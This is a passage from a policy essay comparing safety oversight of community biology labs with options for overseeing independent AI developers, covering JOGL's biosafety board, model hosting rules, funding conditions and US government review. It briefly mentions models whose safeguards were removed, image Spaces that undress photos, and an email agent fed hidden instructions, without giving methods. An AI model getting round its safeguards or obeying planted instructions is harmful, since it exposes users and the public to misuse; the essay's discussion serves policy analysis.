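That person is usually a volunteer with a day job. British organisers told Eireiner that they ran their labs in their free time and handled paperwork, repairs, supplies and events as well as biology. They could not find enough qualified people to train newcomers. In a university, a beginner learns by shadowing a colleague for months, but most community labs can offer only group workshops. Amino Labs, a Canadian company that sells boxed experiments for beginners, advertises its products as a way around the shortage with the line "let the kits be your mentors!" Customers can learn a procedure from a kit, but it doesn't provide a supervisor who would notice what they decide to try next.

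Organisers use the term "zombie spaces" for labs that look active online but hardly ever reply to messages. Eireiner found dozens of unanswered posts from newcomers on labs' Facebook, Slack and Meetup pages, many of them asking about meetings, help with a project or a lab induction. British regulators also had trouble getting replies. For the shared-workplace view, this is a worse failure than a slow help line. Newcomers who ask for an induction and hear nothing may well lose interest, but any who carry on will be working at home without training.

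Other labs have closed or changed direction. MadLab gave up biology for other activities, a group in Nottingham seems to have stopped, and BricoBio in Montreal closed its physical space in 2022. That year, only two community labs in the United Kingdom, in London and Cambridge, had the formal approval needed to work with genetically modified organisms. Organisers in Britain blamed high rents, the pandemic and a lack of funding. Start-ups help keep labs open by paying higher fees, but organisers found them less willing to join in training or help build up the lab. A lab that relies on start-ups for its rent may therefore have fewer people to supervise beginners.

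### Who the surveys leave out

The best-known evidence for the shared-workplace view is the Wilson Center's survey of 359 practitioners, which Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet published in 2013 as *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*. SynBioBeta's summary of the results describes a sociable and mostly unthreatening group. More than 90% worked in group spaces, usually community labs or parts of hackerspaces, which are workshops where hobbyists share tools. While 73% favoured being highly or completely open about their work, 6% wanted total privacy. Only 13% had synthesised a gene, and most worked with level 1 organisms.

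Two of the authors had a stake in the answer, since Grushkin had helped build Genspace and Kuiken was running the expert panel with Bobe. How they recruited respondents matters more. The 359 respondents came from DIYbio.org and other community message boards, according to Vice's *For the Most Part, DIY Biologists Are Not Working on Creating Pandemics*. Someone who worked alone and never posted had little chance of being counted, so the survey was likely to find that most people belonged to a community.

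A later survey has the same weakness. *Envisioning grassroots science* (2025) reports a 28-question survey that Eireiner ran from March to November 2021. She advertised it on Twitter, Facebook, Slack, specialist mailing lists and meet-up groups, and used answers from 152 people. The main DIYbio mailing list alone had over 5,100 members in 2022, so the survey reached only a small fraction even of the people who had joined a list or group. Eireiner warns that her research may under-represent people who work individually or in home laboratories.

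Such people probably exist. Home labs are a key part of amateur biology in Canada, where one of Eireiner's interviewees had a fully working garage lab by 2010. This casts some doubt on the claim that nobody gets far without the community. In Britain and Germany, some people avoided discussing home experiments. Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow (2019) pointed out that biohackers sometimes work in private and generally receive no ethical review. Even in the Wilson Center's sample, the 6% who wanted total privacy would be about 22 people.

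The risk from people who avoid community labs depends on what they can do alone. If tacit knowledge is as important as Jefferson and colleagues believe, most of those without training won't achieve much, and the danger is mainly to themselves. But trained scientists already have the skills, and in the 2021 survey, 76% of respondents held a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. Someone with that background who prefers to work at home can do more than a beginner and needs less help from people who might object.

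Sundaram argues in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021) that debates about regulation tend to ignore how much self-regulation and oversight DIY labs already have. People add to the confusion by using "DIY biology" interchangeably with terms as different as synthetic biology, self-modification and even transhumanism. Canadian lab members told Eireiner that they did not want the public to confuse them with Josiah Zayner, an American who in 2017 publicly injected himself with DNA meant to edit one of his own genes. A policymaker who has Zayner in mind could easily write rules that burden labs that already have safety committees but do nothing about people who experiment on themselves.

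Sundaram also asks whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe, and whether official oversight necessarily makes practice safer. These questions are fair, but they apply equally to a community's own rules. BioCurious's committee shows that the lab takes safety seriously, but someone would have to compare accident records from labs with and without such committees to show that it reduces accidents. Mehlman and colleagues judge the present arrangements, which rely heavily on self-regulation, adequate for now. They also quote Landrain and colleagues, who want amateur biology to find a "binding" way of dealing with safety.

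### Could AI developers supervise one another?

AI developers have communities too, though few meet in person. EleutherAI began in 2020 with volunteers on the chat service Discord, and trained language models that anyone could download. BigScience, in which Hugging Face coordinated about a thousand researchers, released a larger model called BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. In groups like these, many people can see the training data and test results before release, and any of them can object. But this scrutiny applies to models the group builds together. A member who fine-tunes a different model at home doesn't have to show it to anyone, whereas a BioCurious member needs approval even for a personal project.

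Open-source software has a form of review more like BioCurious's committee. The maintainers of a shared program review each proposed change and accept it, ask for revisions or reject it. For example, the maintainer of an email agent could refuse a feature that sends messages without asking the user. But the contributor could then copy the program, add the feature and publish the result that afternoon, whereas an amateur biologist turned away by a lab has to find another lab or equip a room.

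Hackerspaces let independent developers work around other people. A regular who demonstrates an agent there might meet someone who asks what it would do with an email containing hidden instructions. That question could prevent a serious mistake, but whether anyone asks it depends on who turns up.

In 2019 a few conversations stopped a lone developer from releasing a language model. OpenAI had held back the largest version of its model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy and would soon publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and to safety researchers elsewhere, he decided not to. He accepted that developers should get into the habit of caution before somebody builds a very dangerous model, though he was not convinced that his was one. OpenAI released its full version that November, and Leahy helped to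 found EleutherAI the following year.

The people who changed Leahy's mind did not belong to a group with any say over his work. They learned about the file in time to talk to him only because he had announced his plan in advance. A community that wants to have such conversations regularly needs to give developers a reason to show their work early.

Biologists have a reason to join a shared workplace because they need a lab bench. Scudellari's *Biology Hacklabs* describes Patrik D'haeseleer, a bioinformatician at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who could map the genomes of soil bacteria on a computer but was a novice at growing bacteria or isolating DNA. He had always regretted not doing more laboratory work, and a community lab gave him the chance. People like him come for the equipment and accept the safety rules that come with it. An AI developer with a laptop and a rented machine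 already has the equipment, so lacks this reason to join.

An AI collective would have to attract people by offering help they can't easily get alone, most obviously technical help. Someone whose training run keeps failing will often describe the whole project to get it fixed, perhaps weeks before release, when it is still easy to leave out a dangerous set of training data. They are also likely to take a safety question more seriously from the person who just solved their problem than from a stranger.

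Members could also agree to test one another's models before release. A lone developer can run published tests but may struggle to interpret the results. A group that included a biologist and a security engineer could judge more of the answers. Testers could then put their names on the model's page. Many models on Hugging Face attract few downloads, so some developers would probably welcome anything that made strangers more willing to try their work.

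Shared workplaces and community rules would appeal least to developers who want secrecy, or who are skilled enough to manage without help and don't care how many people use the result. Community biology labs also have trouble reaching such people, but they control equipment that is awkward to assemble at home. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power, which anyone with a credit card can rent.

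## The case for tying advice to money, hosting or computing power

Community labs can insist on safety rules because they have benches that amateurs want to use. Supporters of this approach want suppliers of money, hosting or computing power to do the same, helping only developers who take stated safety steps. A developer who would never think of writing to an expert panel may still apply for a grant or upload a model, and the supplier can give them advice then. Unlike a volunteer adviser, the supplier can also refuse to support developers who don't take those steps.

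American universities need a biosafety committee to keep their grants, so their biologists get a reviewer whether or not they look for one. Mehlman and colleagues explain that amateurs pay for their work with savings, lab dues, investors' money and crowdfunding. Backers on Kickstarter gave $35,000 to start BioCurious and about half a million dollars to a company that wanted to sell glowing plants. Neither had to show backers a safety review first, although Kickstarter later barred projects from offering genetically modified organisms as rewards.

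### A safety board for pandemic projects

The closest test of conditional support among amateurs took place on Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), the online platform that Wexler and colleagues studied. Three longtime DIY biologists launched it in 2019 to help people collaborate on open science. In February 2020 it opened an area for COVID-19 work, where anyone could create a project page. People proposed an app for telling a COVID cough from an ordinary one, a test that could diagnose the disease within an hour, and face shields that reused old plastic. By late March, JOGL had about 600 active members on the chat service Slack, and hundreds more were joining every few days.

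To learn how these people handled biosafety, the researchers searched JOGL's public Slack conversations from March to August 2020 for a list of safety terms. They also read whole channels on the subject, project websites and documents, for a total of 1,300 pages. Between February and June 2021, they did 31 interviews, with 13 people who had worked on or discussed biosafety, 12 who had worked on projects and 6 of JOGL's leaders. The researchers couldn't see private messages, and some memories were nearly a year old by the time of the interviews.

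Some early proposals had alarmed experienced members. People talked about collecting swabs, which could have brought the virus into their own labs. One interviewee worried less about "evil doers" than about "incompetent doers", whom an open platform could not screen out. On 11 March Thomas Landrain, JOGL's chief executive, proposed a Biosafety Advisory Board. Its ten members included Todd Kuiken, several founders and directors of community labs, a microbiologist from the US Centers for Disease Control and a former president of ABSA, the biosafety officers' association.

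By early April the Board had published fifteen pages of guidelines. They explained how to assess biological risk and gave specific advice on matters such as collecting samples. They prohibited testing anything on humans or animals without prior approval, and they prohibited offering tests to the public. The Board could work this fast because many members already knew one another and could borrow from a draft of the *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*.

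### Should the Board advise or approve?

Landrain wanted the Board to publish recommendations, answer questions and review projects. Members readily agreed to the first two but disagreed about whether a review should end in advice or a decision.

Some people wanted the Board to approve projects, as a university committee does, and to exclude dangerous ones. One of JOGL's leaders wrote on Slack that if a project was following "a dangerous road" and ignored the Board's warning, JOGL should be able to remove it from the initiative. Others hoped that the community would deal informally with the people behind such projects. Unlike JOGL, however, the community had no way to keep anyone out, because, as one interviewee pointed out, it consisted of whoever claimed to belong to it. One reckless project could have damaged the reputation of every other amateur on the platform.

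Most Board members preferred to advise on projects rather than approve them. Some thought compulsory review would drive amateurs away, and that advice would achieve much the same result without doing so. Others doubted that the Board had any legitimate authority over strangers' projects. A power to approve would also have required rules for applications, violations and appeals, and nobody had written any. Some members feared liability if an approved project hurt someone.

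One member with long experience in biosafety said they had told a researcher "no" perhaps four or five times in their career, because there was nearly always a safe way to do the work. This is a good reason to begin with advice, but a weaker reason to give up the power to refuse. A university researcher who knows that the biosafety officer can stop an experiment may be quicker to accept the officer's changes.

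The advisers got the arrangement they wanted, in which the Board would give guidance and JOGL's leaders would decide whom to exclude and answer for the decision. That was a sensible division of labour, but JOGL never wrote a safety rule for its leaders to enforce. Every new member had to accept a code of conduct that allowed JOGL to expel people for harassment, violence or trolling, but the code didn't cover unsafe experiments. Breaking the biosafety guidelines wasn't grounds for expulsion either, because they were only advisory.

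### The vaccine project

JOGL faced a serious case late in 2020, when the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC) showed interest in joining. RaDVaC had published instructions on its website for making and self-administering a COVID-19 vaccine. By then, nobody had posted on JOGL's public biosafety channel for months, and the Board was no longer discussing JOGL's projects. The Board did not formally assess RaDVaC.

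One of JOGL's leaders was hopeful about an open-source vaccine and suggested discussing how JOGL could support RaDVaC and improve its safety measures. JOGL's leaders then held an informal video call with the group, joined by two Board members who had happened to hear of its interest. One person recalled that JOGL had declined to work with RaDVaC but had not expelled it, while another said JOGL had "shut down" the group. After the call, RaDVaC's members stopped posting on JOGL's Slack.

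Two interviewees, a JOGL leader and a Board member, believed the guidelines had made it possible to refuse RaDVaC. RaDVaC's approach conflicted with the rule on human testing, and JOGL could point to a standard that respected people had written before the dispute began. Another person who had been on the call didn't mention the guidelines when explaining the decision, and Wexler and colleagues accept that JOGL might have turned RaDVaC away without them. If the guidelines did matter, they were still useful months after the people who wrote them had moved on, whereas an advice service stops being useful once its volunteers stop answering.

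However, the refusal could only deny RaDVaC a prominent place on JOGL's platform. It could not prevent anyone from making the vaccine, because the instructions were already public. By refusing, JOGL also lost the chance to improve the group's safety measures, as its own leader had suggested. Wexler and colleagues warn that people whom a community excludes may continue in isolation, where nobody who disagrees with them can influence what they do.

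### What the microgrants achieved

In April 2020 JOGL began offering microgrants of several thousand dollars, using money it had raised from the AXA Research Fund. Applicants had to tick a box to confirm that they had read the biosafety guidelines and would follow them. The interviews with the 12 project participants suggest that this worked much better than simply publishing the document:

| | Knew of the guidelines | Did not know of them |
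|---|---|---|
| Held a microgrant | 8 | 0 |
| Held no microgrant | 1 | 3 |

Nine of the twelve participants had heard of the guidelines, and eight of those nine held a grant. Several Board members and leaders had assumed that hardly anybody knew about the guidelines, and some had trouble finding the document themselves.

The pattern is unlikely to be luck, even with only twelve people. There are 220 ways to pick three people from twelve, but only four ways to pick all three from the four participants without grants. If grants had nothing to do with awareness, the probability of this result would be 4 in 220, or just under 2%. This doesn't show that the box was the cause. People who apply for grants and win them are probably better organised and more involved than those who don't, so they might have come across the guidelines anyway. Twelve volunteers on one platform during an emergency are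 also a poor guide to how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Participants could also know about the guidelines without following them, and none mentioned using them. Some were writing software or making educational material, so laboratory advice was irrelevant to them. Most projects ran out of time or money before they reached any dangerous stage. Several interviewees said the few that got further had leaders with biological training who already worked safely. One Board member thought that "everybody who needed them, knew".

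A funder who wanted more than awareness could ask applicants to answer a question instead of ticking a box. An applicant who has to explain how they will collect and store samples must at least think about it, and an adviser can spot a bad plan. An AI developer might similarly have to state which tests they have run on a model and describe the most worrying result.

### What model hosts require

Hosting is an obvious place to attach conditions because so many developers use the same website, Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and that Nvidia had agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. Huang promised to keep it open to every model builder. A condition for hosting models there would reach hobbyists whom no funder or safety organisation knows about.

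Hugging Face now sets one condition before release. Its policy, as ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* recorded it in August 2026, requires users to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their uploads could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The company had introduced such a duty after pressure from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which had warned that Australians were misusing models from the site. According to eSafety, the duty applies to all account holders. Hugging Face must act if it learns of a breach, and if it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

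The condition is so narrow that the developer of a protein-design tool or an email agent could satisfy it without doing anything. It also doesn't provide anyone for developers who want to comply to ask about which steps are appropriate. Ask a Biosafety Expert had the opposite limitation, since it gave advice but could not enforce it.

The site's other safety measures do different jobs. A partner company, Protect AI, scans uploads for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. This protects downloaders' computers, but a model that passes the scan can still help someone plan an attack. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes model cards, pages where developers can explain a model's limitations and biases. Writing one carefully might help a developer notice a problem. Another user who notices a problem first can report the model, which opens a public discussion, according to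 Hugging Face's *Moderation*. People may already have downloaded the model by then.

Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, small applications that visitors can use in a web browser. In July 2026 the watchdog group AI Forensics examined the site's highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. Seven of nine undressed a picture of a clothed woman when given a six-word instruction. In a wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, the group's *Unmoderated by Design* found evidence of output moderation in just 3%, although Hugging Face's policies prohibit sexual images made without the subject's consent. Brandstätter (2026) reported that the European Commission was examining the findings.

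In a letter on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan then asked the company what review it carried out before a Space went public. She noted that Hugging Face had reportedly admitted a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards and had said it could not filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Even if the company cannot monitor every use of every Space, it would be far easier to check a Space once, before the site promotes it. AI Forensics found the problem with a single prompt, and a host could run the same test automatically.

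Models are harder to judge than most of what websites host. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, say this is because an AI system can contain objectionable content and also be an open-ended tool. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks the rules, but the harm a model does depends largely on how people later use it.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers, but the rule is awkward to apply. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose descriptions indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. It took down one that its creator had openly marketed for attacks, but left others with similar descriptions online. The developer of a tool for removing safeguards argued that the tool merely "turns a model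 into an answering machine". If a host judges models by their stated purpose, uploaders can comply most easily by rewriting the description. A condition based on test results would be harder to evade.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has resisted policing models at all. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) records that in 2025 the Australian regulator told GitHub it counted as a "model distribution platform" under Australian rules. eSafety wanted GitHub's terms to require uploaders to take appropriate steps to keep models from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. GitHub replied that its site was not meant for models, since it blocks ordinary files larger than 100 mebibytes and its separate system for large files also has limits. It added that it could not detect misuse because it doesn't run the models. In June eSafety answered that users could still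 upload models, even if doing so was inconvenient, and that the rules also covered supporting code. The dispute remains unresolved in the published letters.

The file-size argument is reasonable for large models, but it doesn't apply to much of what independent developers make. The thin tables that a developer trains with low-rank adaptation can fit within GitHub's ordinary file-size limit, and an agent may consist entirely of code.

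### Computing grants and research funders

A supplier of computing power can intervene earlier than a host, before the model exists. Connor Leahy, the student who decided against publishing a copy of GPT-2, trained it on chips that Google lent to researchers for free. Google could have asked him about his release plans before he started. The programme, now called TPU Research Cloud, expects participants to share their research publicly, which encourages release. It also expects them to follow Google's AI principles, but these are too general to help someone decide whether a particular model is safe to publish. Thinking Machines' safety research credits are only for work on that subject, so they don't reach hobbyists with other projects, even those who would gladly take advice.

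The drawback of asking early is that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it. A supplier could provide enough computing power for training and testing, then hold back the rest until the developer has shown the results to an adviser. Research funders could hold back part of a grant in the same way. But many independent projects need no grant. A person who can fine-tune a small model on a chip rented by the hour may not think a few hundred dollars is worth filling in an application, let alone going through a safety review.

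### The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund

GitHub already divides its support like this in its Secure Open Source Fund, which is for people who maintain open-source software. When GitHub announced the fund in November 2024, it planned to spend $1.25 million on 125 projects. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which had helped pay for Ask a Biosafety Expert, was among the backers. Each project gets $10,000 and three weeks of training, at five to ten hours a week. The maintainers agree security goals for their project with GitHub's experts, who also hold office hours throughout the year.

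GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes funding as tied to "verified security improvements". Projects receive $6,000 during the training and $2,000 at each of two check-ins, after six and twelve months. So $4,000 of the $10,000 arrives well after the course has ended, when maintainers would otherwise have less reason to keep up the work. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports that the fourth session, which began in late April 2026, added $100,000 in cloud computing credits per project.

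GitHub's figures suggest that participants do what it asks. Its *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that 99% of the 67 projects in the third session finished with GitHub's core security features switched on. This is better evidence than a ticked box, because GitHub can see whether a feature is on. But it is weak evidence that the software became safer, because GitHub chose the projects, makes the security tools, and gives no comparison with similar projects that received nothing.

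One participant in the fourth session was OpenClaw, an AI assistant that Peter Steinberger started in November 2025. GitHub invited OpenClaw because it was growing faster than anything else on the site. By the end of the session, its maintainers had written a plan for responding to security incidents and audited the automated processes that build and test their code. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainer Josh Lehman said that AI agents can do almost anything for a programmer, but "you still have to know what to ask them to do". He said the course had taught him what to ask. The biosafety panel could do little for people who wrote to it without a specific question, but a course can teach such people what to ask.

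Steinberger and the other maintainers also described a conflict between safety and convenience. When they restricted what OpenClaw could do on a user's computer, users complained, but looser settings could lead to security incidents. A volunteer adviser can recommend stricter settings, but the maintainers then have to deal with the complaints. Money and expert backing make it easier for the maintainers to keep those settings.

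However, the fund supports software that people already use. Applicants must currently maintain an open-source project, and GitHub looks for individuals and small teams whose work is growing fast or important to other programs. OpenClaw had been public for about five months when its session began. A developer with an unreleased model and no users could not get in. The training is also narrower than what such a developer may need. It helps maintainers protect software from attackers, but not decide whether to release a model that works as intended.

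The fund is also small, having supported 188 projects in its first four sessions, whereas Hugging Face probably gains more than a thousand models a day. A host could not give every uploader three weeks of training, and most wouldn't need it. It could instead ask everyone a few questions, such as whether the model designs biological sequences, can act without confirmation or has had its safeguards removed. It could then offer expert help to the few whose answers suggest a serious risk.

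### Going to another supplier

One objection to all these schemes is that a developer who dislikes one supplier's conditions can go to another. This has already happened with hosting. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited new laws and pressure from the companies that handle its card payments. Users organised on Discord to save the banned models. By July more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

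Supporters of conditions can reply that only a few suppliers matter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos online to a small number of models. People get variants of these models largely through a few sites, including Civitai. If all those sites refused a model, its developer could still post it somewhere obscure, but fewer people would find it. Alan Woodward, a security researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, made a similar point about hacking models. Determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, he said, but that differs from offering the result to everyone on a popular website.

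The Civitai case is also a poor test of conditions imposed before release. The banned models were already public, and the site gave their creators notice before removing them, so users had time to copy the files. If Civitai had refused the models at upload, there would have been no collection there to copy. Their creators could have uploaded them to Hugging Face instead, but each would have had to do so separately, and a rule shared by the two hosts would have stopped them there too. Payment processors could encourage such a rule, since their pressure helped change Civitai's policy.

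Most independent developers have much less reason to move than people who want to distribute sexual images of strangers. A student who has fine-tuned a model and forgotten to test it is likely to answer a few questions on a form to post it on Hugging Face, because other people will look for it there. Moving elsewhere would take more effort than filling in the form. This depends on the condition being easy to meet. If a host demanded six weeks of outside testing for every model, careful developers who couldn't afford it would leave along with the reckless ones, and the host could no longer advise any of them.

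## The case for advice from a public agency

A host or funder can push developers to seek advice, but somebody still has to give it. Volunteers have found this hard to keep up, as with Ask a Biosafety Expert and JOGL's Board. People who favour a public agency think safety advice should be a government service, like a poisons hotline. Taxes would pay the staff, and the agency would replace anyone who left.

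An agency can also test products and find hazards that a volunteer reading a question at home can't. In 2017 Bavarian authorities tested gene-editing kits that Josiah Zayner's company sold to amateurs. The kits were supposed to contain a harmless strain of *E. coli*, but the officials found bacteria that can cause disease. A buyer would have had no reason to ask an expert panel about the bacteria, and the panel could not have detected them from a written question.

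For AI, a public agency's most important advantage may be access to secret information. Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in industrial control software. An intelligence agency may know that criminals are already attacking that software, or that a water company still runs an old version of it. However, the agency might not be able to give the developer its reasons, and unexplained advice not to publish is hard to accept from a stranger.

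Supporters argue that an agency with the power to punish people need not frighten them away if it offers help first. University biologists take questions to a biosafety officer who can stop their experiments because they expect the officer to help them fix a problem before stopping anything. An agency could earn the same trust by advising people who come forward and reserving penalties for those who ignore the advice.

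### Canada, Britain and Germany

Eireiner's interviews, published in 2025, allow a rare comparison of how amateurs in different countries regard the agencies that oversee them. She interviewed 23 people, eight in Canada, eight in Germany and seven in Britain, and also consulted five regulators. She found the amateurs mostly through community events and labs, so she was unlikely to reach people who avoid the authorities. The groups were also small enough for one talkative person to shape the findings for a country, and most of the British remarks she quotes about regulation come from a single lab organiser.

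The Public Health Agency of Canada hosted national summits for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020. One participant recalled that officials had noticed unregulated labs appearing and wanted to find out how much of a threat they were. The agency invited groups from across the country to present their work at the first summit. Officials could see what the labs were doing, and organisers met experienced people from other cities who could help them. The agency stayed in touch afterwards, and one long-standing member said of its officials, "they trust us". Eireiner found that, of the amateurs in the three countries, Canadians viewed their regulators most favourably.

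Some of this praise was for leaving people alone. One Canadian said the agency had done a good job simply because it had not added more rules, and another wanted officials to keep their "hands off". Canada requires a licence for work with human pathogens that need containment above level 1. Community labs mostly do work that doesn't need this licence, so the agency probably rarely had reason to refuse them anything. The interviews can't show whether people would still praise the agency if it did. They also can't show whether the summits led anybody to work more safely.

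Britain's Health and Safety Executive has taken a more passive approach. It offers DIY biologists a contact point but doesn't keep up direct communication with them. It relies on outsiders, such as academics who study the movement, to learn what they are doing. Most of the British interviewees had never heard from a regulator and had seen no need to approach one. The few who had been in contact all ran community labs and were pleased with the service. They got quick replies, and one considered the Executive's written guidance on genetic modification far more detailed than anything in the United States. When the Executive was reviewing its rules after Brexit, one of its policy staff spent an evening at that organiser's lab and, according to the organiser, was "not scared" by the end of the visit.

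British law requires people who run a lab to notify the Health and Safety Executive before anyone on the premises genetically modifies an organism. Someone growing soil bacteria at home has no similar reason to contact the agency.

Many German amateurs, by contrast, were eager to talk to regulators but could not find the right one. Germany's states oversee laboratories, using procedures designed for conventional institutions. Interviewees were unsure whether to approach a regional, state or federal office. One asked Eireiner whether she knew anyone at a ministry, adding, "I wouldn't know who to contact. Someone? Anyone?"

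Most of these people accepted Germany's strict regulation of genetic engineering, and several gave Eireiner long lists of possible accidents and how to prevent them. They wanted the authorities to spell out which standards applied to a lab outside an institution. They also complained that calling a room a laboratory can bring in requirements that a volunteer group can't afford. Some groups worked in basements, gardens and temporary spaces instead, where an inspector is less likely to visit.

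An agency for independent AI developers would need one well-publicised address to avoid Germany's problem, and would also need to go where developers gather to avoid Britain's. Canada's method would be cheap to copy. A government could invite a few dozen people who publish popular fine-tuned models or agents to spend two days showing officials how they do their work. Officials would learn something about the developers' habits, and the developers would learn whom to call.

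### When the adviser is the police

In the United States, a law enforcement agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), also sought out amateur biologists. From about 2009, agents from its directorate for weapons of mass destruction, most visibly Edward You, attended student and amateur events, including iGEM. In June 2012, it invited DIY biologists from several countries to a workshop in Walnut Creek, near San Francisco. The FBI encouraged labs to get to know the weapons specialist in their nearest field office and to report anything suspicious.

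Many amateurs knew what had happened to Steve Kurtz, an artist and professor in Buffalo, New York, who used bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. In May 2004 Kurtz woke to find that his wife had died, and called the emergency services. The police noticed his petri dishes and laboratory equipment and alerted the FBI. Agents detained him and searched the house in protective suits. His wife had died of heart failure, and the bacteria were harmless kinds used in schools.

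Prosecutors looked into bioterrorism charges, but a grand jury indicted Kurtz for mail and wire fraud instead. Prosecutors alleged that Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had ordered $256 worth of bacteria for Kurtz through a university account. Both men faced up to 20 years in prison. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2007. A judge dismissed the case against Kurtz in April 2008, at about the time the first DIY biology groups were forming.

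Kurtz had not asked anyone for safety advice, so his case is little evidence of how officials would treat a person who did. But an amateur could reasonably conclude from it that drawing official attention was dangerous even if the experiment was safe. The FBI's outreach was partly an attempt to change that impression. It won over some American organisers, who thought a lab was less likely to be raided after a neighbour's complaint if the local agent already knew it. Others, especially in Europe, disliked being asked to watch their fellow members for a foreign police force.

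The FBI was also the wrong adviser for most of what amateurs wanted to know, because it focused on deliberate misuse and they were asking about waste, gloves and ventilation. A developer who fears that their email agent may send the wrong message has a similar kind of question. If the only official available is an investigator, that developer will probably ask a friend instead. A public advice service would do better to keep its staff separate from investigators and to publish in advance the few circumstances in which it would pass on what people told it.

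### The American review before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced AI models. It followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos and its ability to find security flaws. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

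1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, consults other officials and decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected "trusted partners".
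4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can strengthen their defences early.

The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. It refers to "AI developers" and sets no minimum size, so in principle a person working alone could take the second step. That step addresses something close to what an independent developer most needs to know, which is whether a model is dangerous enough to require special care.

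The version the government later built is much narrower. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. People briefed on the meetings told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out.

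Mitchell (2026) soon reported in *SCOOP* that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, though it is unclear whether it has done so. Mitchell also quoted Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, who said nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects to leaving open models out, on the grounds that a model is no less risky because people can download it.

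Smaller developers have had trouble learning the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework mainly to large companies and largely left out smaller and open-source ones. On 9 September, 28 organisations from left and right asked the president to publish it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) accepts that some details may need to stay secret but argues that hiding the rest puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. A month later, the government still had not published a definition of a covered frontier model or criteria for trusted partners, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The same article objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who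 meets it, which leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments.

In practice an independent developer can't use this review. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model is excluded because the model is open. Someone who builds an agent on a company's closed model has no new model to submit. A protein-design tool might be dangerous, but the classified test measures hacking. Even a lone developer with an eligible model would struggle to meet the conditions, because during the review the model must be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider whether their staff will need security clearances.

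The administration intended the review to be selective. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reported that on the day of the signing, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models because doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Selective review also makes practical sense, since no classified laboratory could examine every model uploaded to Hugging Face. But a government that reserves its experts for the strongest closed models has not provided an advice service for the developers of other models.

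It may also have trouble gaining people's trust. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting. He gave the example of Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. A large company can hire lawyers to deal with such a threat, but a student who has an unusual model and remembers the Kurtz case might avoid contacting the NSA.

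### The government testing centres

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is less intimidating. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no police powers and is best known for measurement. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which first signed in 2024, have renegotiated their terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

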